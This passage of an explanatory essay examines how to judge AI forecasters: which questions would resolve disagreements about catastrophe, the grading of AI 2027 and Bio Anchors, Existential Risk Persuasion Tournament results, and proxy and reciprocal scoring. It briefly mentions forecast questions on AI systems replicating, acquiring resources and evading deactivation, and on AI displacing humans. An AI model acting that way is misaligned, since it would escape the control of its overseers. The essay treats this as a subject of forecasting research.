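
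A second measure, value of discrimination, is how much learning the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. In an ideal case, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 40%, but they disagree only about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. If both think catastrophe is very likely with such growth and very unlikely without it, they will agree by 2030 whether or not the growth happens.

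The best question for bringing sceptics and concerned participants together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. In the pair Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate it, the sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap by moving them to 0.22% and 30.5%. A "no", which both thought more likely, would narrow it by moving them to 0.196% and 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement on a logarithmic measure, equivalent to narrowing the gap to 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by likelihood, gives about 21.7 points. On either calculation, the gap is expected to narrow by only about one point.

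The same forecasts look more useful to someone who wants to know which group better understands the near future. In the table, the first two columns of figures give each group's median probability, and the last two show how much each answer would multiply the odds that the concerned group is the one with the better understanding.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
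|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 |
| US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Supporters of one US party are twice as likely to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |

Either answer to the question about testing would sharply separate the groups, but the median participant on each side would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe in response. The answer would show which group better understood AI policy, and both groups thought this had little to do with whether AI will destroy humanity. The question about economic growth also had no value for the median participant on either side, partly because many saw no clear link between growth and the risk.

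For each group, the most valuable question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have lowered its median forecast to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs, but the median sceptic's forecast would not have changed. Such an indicator is little help to an outsider who is trying to decide whom to believe.

The gap between the two sides' forecasts persisted for good reasons. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that figure above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts must equal their present one. The two sides also disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected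 this by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years at 40%, fairly close to the sceptics' 30%.

Another reason, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests, is that a question that could settle a large disagreement probably can't exist, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. The ideal pair above shows that this isn't always true, since two people can disagree widely precisely because they expect different things by 2030. With 22 participants and mostly ten-minute forecasts, the study may have missed better questions. Participants also considered each indicator separately, so we don't know how much their views would change if several surprising things happened together.

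### Conditional trees

The institute also tried getting indicators from interviews. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. That chance could depend on an earlier event, so the answers formed a tree that branched on whether the earlier event had happened.

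The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated each event's probability and said how their forecast of extinction would change if the event happened and if it didn't. The ranking again used the value of information, this time as a percentage of what a person would gain by learning for certain whether extinction would happen. This allows comparisons between forecasters who start with very different amounts of uncertainty.

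McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question, with an average score of 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor about the Turing test, one of the better popular questions, scored 0.27%. People follow that bet because they care about machine intelligence, but these superforecasters found it almost uninformative about extinction.

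The scores depend on forecasters' guesses about how they would react, and the researchers want to check in 2030 whether the forecasters change their minds as they predicted. A high score also shows only that the answer would matter to the person who gave the score. Anyone choosing between two forecasters still needs to know whether they gave the event different probabilities.

### Grading a scenario before it ends

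Scenario writers can supply many indicators at once. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to pair scenarios with groups of forecasting questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is coming true. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt at something like this for AI. In its scenario, a leading company automates its coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by the end of that year. The scenario also gives dated figures for revenue, computing power and test scores along the way.

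AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how much each figure had changed with the change predicted in the scenario. A score of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall result in February 2026 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

Progress varied widely across the individual measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the forecasting group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

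The average also depends on the weighting. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group averaged by category instead, arguing that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. This reason is sensible, and averaging by category also gave a less favorable figure.

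AI Futures Project's latest grading, as of early October, is from August 2026 and raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from changes in method, since it dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which the scenario had done badly. The largest miss was on how much the public cares about AI. The graders wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey question, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but a neutral grader would be better placed to excuse the miss.

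Outsiders have also examined the scenario, but without a full set of independent measurements. Observer (2026) judged it right about AI agents for coding and research but wrong about the economy, saying disruption had begun earlier and less evenly than the scenario suggested. It relied on the group's own figure for the overall pace. An assessment on the blog Second Thoughts highlighted a score of 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the scenario's authors replied that this score was mostly due to a lower estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, rather than slow growth since then.

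The bigger problem with using pace to judge a forecaster is that it compares the scenario only with reality, not with other forecasts. The scenario's miss on SWE-bench looks bad alone, but respondents to a separate forecasting survey for 2025 also guessed too high, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. So SWE-bench gives little reason to prefer the survey to the scenario. Revenue may favor the scenario, because the respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while the scenario came close on OpenAI's. Some of the scenario's successes took no foresight. The graders call one passage, about how companies train AI to follow written principles, an easy prediction because it was already true when the scenario was published.

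### The most likely path and the untested ending

A detailed story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague claims are more likely to be true but that a concrete story is worth working through even if it is unlikely. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full, though it could still be more likely than any other story of the same length.

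The most likely date can also differ from the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 10% considers 2027 the most likely year, but their median might be 2030 or later. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, and the group's forecasting model gave December 2028. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 would become about 35, putting the milestone in early 2028. That is later than in the scenario but still before Lifland's median, so the slower pace doesn't show that he was too optimistic.

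The group uses this sort of stretching to turn pace into a new date. On the February figure, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power. The August figures imply dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. A pace of 75% implies mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implies early 2028.

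Kokotajlo gave the pace little weight, and it moved his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier. He was more impressed that three other methods, based on AI's effect on programmers' speed, on revenue and on METR's task lengths, gave similar dates. But the three methods are not independent, because Kokotajlo supplied the assumptions for all of them and all three quantities tend to rise as AI improves. Multiplying their evidence would therefore repeat the mistake with Ann's milestone. AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that suited their existing views, though it says they tried not to look at the results first.

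The calculation also assumes that the rest of the scenario will follow in order. Suppose two people agree about everything up to automated coding, but one expects superintelligence a year later and the other a decade later. They would have made the same predictions for 2025 and 2026, so they would get the same grades for those years. AI Futures Project itself doubts that anyone will be able to say with high confidence at the end of 2026 whether the rapid rise will begin in 2027. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly argues that nobody can grade a claim that a model has the right goals until something goes seriously wrong.

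*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) provides a rival forecast to compare with the scenario, which a better test needs. It predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. In the scenario, the opposite happens during 2027, so most of the evidence that could favor one forecast over the other is still to come.

### When the indicators are right and the date is not

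Early indicators can also make a poor forecast of a date look good. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive in a report known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected the growth of AI developers' effective computation, which is the amount of computation they can buy multiplied by improvements in how efficiently they use it. AGI becomes likely when effective computation reaches the amount needed for training, which in her central estimate was around the 2050s.

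*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that much of Cotra's Bio Anchors report held up. AI did improve mainly through huge increases in computation, which many critics had doubted would happen. Cotra was also close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. Anyone who checked those indicators would have had good reason to trust the report. Yet the retrospective finds the report's predicted date implausible and says most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

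Most of the error came from the efficiency of AI training. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, while later estimates put them at about 200%. The estimates the blog uses show that the amount of computation developers can buy actually grew 3.6-fold each year. At that rate, developers who needed a trillion times more effective computation would get it in about 18 years if efficiency grew 30% a year. If efficiency grew 200% a year, they would need fewer than 12 years, so one wrong input can move the forecast date by years even when the others are accurate.

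Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on training efficiency than on any other part of her model. Her main source found that the computation needed to match an old image-recognition system halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like this image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the savings. For someone judging the forecast in 2020, new evidence on training efficiency would have been a better indicator than another year of spending figures, because it bore on the least certain part of the forecast.

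The date is still unresolved. In the AI Impacts surveys, dates for human-level AI depended heavily on how the question defined it, so Cotra's forecast of the 2050s may still look reasonable under some definitions. The blog's verdict uses expectation-based updating, since it compares her answer with what informed people now believe.

### Better AI and a transformed economy

Some forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do disagree about how much it will matter. The commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks people who made the first prediction were clearly right, since AI has repeatedly done things that others said it never would. That makes him more puzzled by the lack of rapid economic growth and mass job losses.

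A correct prediction about AI capabilities is a reason to trust the forecaster over someone who denied that AI could improve so fast, but not over someone who expected the same improvement and doubted its economic effects. In the dispute over catastrophe, for example, the concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. The arrival of such a system would barely favour one group over the other, unless its timing favoured one of them.

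Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows why test scores are an ambiguous early indicator. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, so scores carry some information about the two groups. But a person can also expect a long wait because they think tests are a poor guide to real progress, and higher scores wouldn't prove them wrong. According to Epoch AI, this view of tests is a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

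Economic indicators are closer to what is in dispute, but they need the same check. Observer cites an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent US graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall, as a sign that AI is already displacing junior workers. The gap favours people who predicted a transformed economy only if those who predicted little change would have thought it less likely. New graduates can struggle to find work for many reasons other than AI.

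## Does accuracy on short-run questions show who is right about the long run?

Nine of the eleven sceptics in the dispute over catastrophe were superforecasters. They had earned that title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, while the dispute was about the year 2100. Anyone who sides with them because of their record assumes that people who are more accurate about the near future are also more accurate about the distant future.

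Accuracy on short-run questions plausibly carries over to the long run, because checking how often similar things have happened before and avoiding overconfidence should help at any range. But superforecasters proved themselves in the US intelligence agencies' tournament, which used questions that would resolve soon, about events to which the question writers gave a 10% to 90% chance (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, *False Dichotomy Alert*). On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. When Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote, nobody had tested whether the same methods work for rare catastrophes. They see statistical reasons to expect the advantage to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

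### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed tournaments that would hold people accountable for short-run accuracy while looking for ways to advance debates about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the tournament rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

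The tournament's 172 questions ranged from events due within two or three years to human extinction by 2100. Because the same people answered both short-run and long-run questions, the institute could later check whether those who were accurate on the short-run questions had given different answers to the long-run ones.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument did not materially change either side's view.

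### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

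However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A rule that always predicts no change also predicts no catastrophe by 2100, but its good score on these questions is no reason to believe that prediction.

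The participants' largest errors were about technology. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened in AI. The table shows those probabilities for three tests of language models and for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The last column shows the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour, which is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

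| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

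The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. That may be one reason the overall scores were so close. A person's average score over all 38 questions is therefore a poor guide to how well they understand AI.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute then sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

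This makes it hard to argue that the superforecasters must be right about extinction because they have better records, or that the experts must be right because they did better on AI. But it doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting, because a real link between the two could easily fail to appear in these data.

A correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts shows only whether accurate people tend to give higher or lower answers. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%. The accurate forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation is zero, even though the accurate forecasters are much better guides.

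Luck and the narrow range of skill among participants also weaken a correlation. Suppose that in the general population, skill and beliefs about risk have a correlation of 0.4. If participants' skill varied only half as much as the population's, the correlation among them would be

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2 + (0.4 \times 0.5)^2}} \approx 0.21.$$

If only 30% of the variation in their scores came from skill and the rest from luck, the measured correlation would fall further, to $0.21 \times \sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.12. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone produces correlations between -0.15 and 0.15 95% of the time, so a correlation of 0.12 would probably go undetected. The 0.5 and the 30% are guesses, but the public's much lower scores suggest that the tournament's participants came from a fairly narrow range of skill.

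Short-run questions also provide very little information about rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 0.5%. If those risks stay constant from 2022 to 2100, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is about 7.5% on the first view and 32% on the second. That difference would matter a great deal to a government. Yet three years without a catastrophe raise the odds that the first forecaster is right, rather than the second, by a factor of only 1.012.

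Finally, the distant questions require knowledge that the early ones don't test. Knowing recent scores and how much companies are spending helps a forecaster predict how well AI will do on a mathematics test next year. Judging whether AI could kill everyone by 2100 also requires a view on what goals AI systems will have, whether people could still switch them off and how governments would react. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting test scores without having thought much about these issues.

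### Many misses with one cause

The ratios in the table of AI outcomes multiply to about 65. If the four questions were independent, someone who began undecided between the two groups should now be 98% confident that the experts' forecasts of AI progress were better. But the questions were related, because the same companies used much the same methods to improve AI at mathematics, exams and reading. Anyone who underestimated those methods was likely to be wrong on all four questions.

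There is a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster's errors on $n$ questions are equally large on average and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. The average error then varies as much as it would over this many independent questions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.3, $m$ is 10/3.7, or 2.7, so the ten questions carry about as much information as two or three independent ones. If each question alone would double the odds in a forecaster's favor, ten independent questions would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise trust from 50% to 99.9%. The ten correlated questions would multiply the odds by roughly $2^{2.7}$, or 6.5, and raise trust to 87%. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.3 no number of them can carry more information than 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent questions.

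Nobody knows the correlation between the four AI questions. If it is 0.3, they count as about two independent questions, and the factor of 65 shrinks to about 9. If it is 0.7, they count as about 1.3, and the factor shrinks to about 4. Either factor is still a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts on AI progress, but a much weaker one than four independent misses would be.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a disagreement among forecasting specialists over these misses. Some think the misses need no special explanation, because good forecasters are bound to be wrong sometimes. In their view, since AI abilities rise together, all the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 may amount to one large error, which need not continue. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method, which starts from how often something has happened in the past and adjusts a little for present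 conditions, fails for AI. They think people may have done better by reasoning from one big idea, such as the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computation.

If the misses were one piece of bad luck, they reveal little about who will be right in 2040, but if the method is at fault, superforecasters will probably go on underestimating AI. The bad-luck explanation has some support, because forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon. A better test is what forecasters predicted after seeing the first surprises.

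### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a larger exercise that can provide this test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years (*Introducing LEAP*). In the panel's first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize. The experts expected large changes from AI, but most of their forecasts fell far short of what company leaders had predicted. They also disagreed a great deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

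In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of these forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The clearest comparisons were:

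| Measure | Most forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Below Todd's figure | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Below Todd's figure | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | A range that included the outcome | 5.7% |

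Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may have been too high.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a survey at the end of 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem around 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. If the median researcher thought the chance was the same every year, they gave this about a 4% chance of happening by then. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He cautions that mathematicians have not formally validated the proof and might take several years to do so.

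The panel began after the early XPT surprises, so the new underestimates are stronger evidence than a repeat of the old ones would be. Forecasters had a chance to correct themselves and apparently didn't correct enough. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation, though by less than four independent results would, because three of the four rows in the table measure AI abilities that rise together. Forecasters do seem to be adjusting. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

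Todd has a stake in this comparison. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. If almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, his article looks cautious rather than credulous. He also chose which forecasts to compare and graded his own, though he is frank about his misses.

Epoch AI found, however, that the median forecasts in a survey about progress during 2025 were mostly about right for five tests related to AI research. The respondents were largely junior AI professionals who took the prospect of human-level AI seriously. So whether almost everyone underestimated AI depends partly on which people and tests one counts.

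Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders needs the most caution. He writes that people would have done pretty well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. But he arrived at this rule after seeing the results, and it is loose enough that many failed forecasts would pass. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk's prediction from late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. If we allow that one-year forecast up to three times as long, as Todd's rule does, it doesn't fail until late 2027.

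Prominent optimists without top jobs also made predictions that clearly failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one who gave a 60% chance that a certain series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and another who offered to bet that his own company would have AGI by the end of that year. The collection also marks Gary Marcus as correct for predicting that, by the end of 2025, no single AI system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

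### Capability, growth and catastrophe

Even if Todd's ranking is right, it covers only AI capabilities and revenue. He and most other forecasters agreed, correctly, that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Superforecasters and AI specialists disagree less about long-range economic growth than their views on AI progress might suggest. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop* summarises a 2026 survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The superforecasters leaned towards slower AI development by 2030, while the AI specialists and the public leaned a little towards faster. But when the researchers asked about growth if AI does advance rapidly, only the specialists from the AI industry expected the US economy to grow by more than 4% a year. Superforecasters have underestimated AI test scores, which is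 a good reason to move towards the AI specialists' view of how fast AI will develop. The specialists' better record gives them much less of an advantage in forecasting economic growth, because nobody has yet seen whether rapid AI progress produces rapid growth.

Having foreseen gold at the mathematics olympiad is a weaker guide still to whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Accuracy at longer range

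All these results cover a few years at most. The best forecasters keep a clear advantage as the horizon extends toward a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

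Evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that a proper experiment would require collecting many such forecasts and waiting at least ten years, so most arguments rely on a few famous successes or failures.

Public forecasting sites don't supply the missing long-range data. Few of Metaculus's resolved questions ran for long enough. Open Philanthropy studied 111 Metaculus questions about AI, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and only 69 had resolved unambiguously. PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, has more long-range forecasts. Of 47,548 forecasts there, 1,369 had horizons of more than five years. Surprisingly, these had a better average Brier score than the forecasts for the coming year, 0.140 against 0.162.

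People ask different questions about the distant future, so better scores on long-range forecasts almost certainly don't mean that it is easier to predict. If long-range questions are mostly about dramatic events that rarely happen, a forecaster can score well by saying "probably not" every time. Even perfect forecasts have a lower, and therefore better, expected score for events with a 10% chance (0.09) than for coin tosses (0.25). Forecasts for a single event can therefore get worse with distance while the average score improves. PredictionBook's users still expected more events to happen than did, and this bias grew with the time horizon.

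In the best long-range test, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline had passed in 2022. The questions covered subjects that change slowly but do sometimes change, to give forecasters a fair chance.

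Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy declined for events further in the future, and it declined faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. It suggests checking whether experts in a field can beat outsiders on questions due soon, and trusting their long-range forecasts more if they can. But the comparison is between groups and topics, so it doesn't show that the individuals who did best over five years also did best over 25.

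History might also have turned out differently, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They acknowledge small samples, a crude definition of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule, and write that the study's main value is to encourage better studies.

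AI forecasters may eventually let researchers test long-range accuracy without waiting for predictions to come due. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would remove all information about recent events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast them. Companies already test their systems on past questions by giving them only the information available at the time. If a system contained no information from after 1990, researchers could score its 25-year forecasts immediately, though they would have to be sure that no later information had leaked in. This would measure how quickly an AI system's accuracy declines as it forecasts further ahead, but a human forecaster's accuracy might decline differently.

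The next large set of answers to the XPT's questions is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the odds on the experts' view will be multiplied by nine, so someone who gave the two views equal odds will move from 50% to 90% confidence in the experts' view. If he doesn't, their confidence will fall only to 48%.

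## Can forecasts be scored against other people's forecasts?

The XPT's organisers wanted to reward good work before 2030, so they also asked participants to predict what the other participants would say. They could turn those predictions into intersubjective scores as soon as the tournament ended, without waiting for any outcome.

### Distance from a good crowd

The simplest method is proxy scoring, in which the scorer treats the average forecast of a large or skilled group as if it were the answer. If the group's average is 70% and a forecaster says 80%, the forecaster's score is the squared difference, 0.01.

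This can work because individual errors partly cancel in an average. Let $p$ be the true probability of the event, $f$ the forecast and $c$ the panel's estimate. If the panel is right on average but varies around the truth with variance $v$, the score to expect is

$$(f-p)^2 + v.$$

The ordinary Brier score has the same first term, with $p(1-p)$ in place of $v$. Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating the true probability, but a good panel adds much less noise than an outcome does. When the true probability is 70%, as in the earlier example, a forecaster who says 90% will usually score better against the outcome than one who says 70%. Against the panel, the forecaster who says 70% scores better whenever the panel's estimate is below 80%. If the panel is typically off by 10 points, $v$ is 0.01 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.21, so one question scored against the panel separates the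 two forecasters about as well as 21 questions scored against outcomes.

All this depends on the panel being right on average. If the panel is biased by $b$, the expected score becomes $(f-p-b)^2 + v$, and the best-scoring forecast is the truth plus $b$.

Proxy scoring can also discourage people from saying what they know. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two players who label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Scoring people against an average instead of a single partner reduces this problem. But Lehmann's argument for honesty still holds only if each forecaster thinks the crowd's combined estimate is better than their own.

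### Predicting what another group will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed openly asking forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into groups that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will say about a question is to study it carefully.

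The payment rule alone does not guarantee this. The researchers imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If the other two will say 0, the third should say 0 as well, and the same is true of 100 million and 500 million. Agreement on any of the three answers is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer.

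The researchers remove the two lazy equilibria by assuming that at least one of the three always does the work and that the other two know it. Answers of 0 and 100 million then can't win, so the others must do the work too, provided the prize is worth the effort. Everyone must also expect that anybody who does the work will reach the same answer. That assumption fails for some of the most important questions about AI. In the dispute over catastrophe, the two sides were still far apart after weeks of study, so a diligent forecaster would still have had to guess which view would prevail in the other group.

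People do sometimes settle on bad equilibria. Lehmann describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to each other's reports. They quickly began to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. However, the game made it easy to coordinate, and telling the truth took no effort, whereas honest forecasting usually does.

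A forecaster may also leave out a fact that the other group is unlikely to know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with obscure facts, but not with an unusual judgement about what well-known facts mean.

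### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In the first of their two studies, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after checks on attention and consistency. They asked participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by Brier score, another could win them for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third entered a random draw for the same prizes. Brier scoring also applied to the panel's 17 superforecasters.

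The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations. Zero is the average error of the group in the random draw, and lower is better. The first measure uses only each person's middle estimate for a quantity, and the second uses five points from their whole range.

| Group | People | Middle estimate | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
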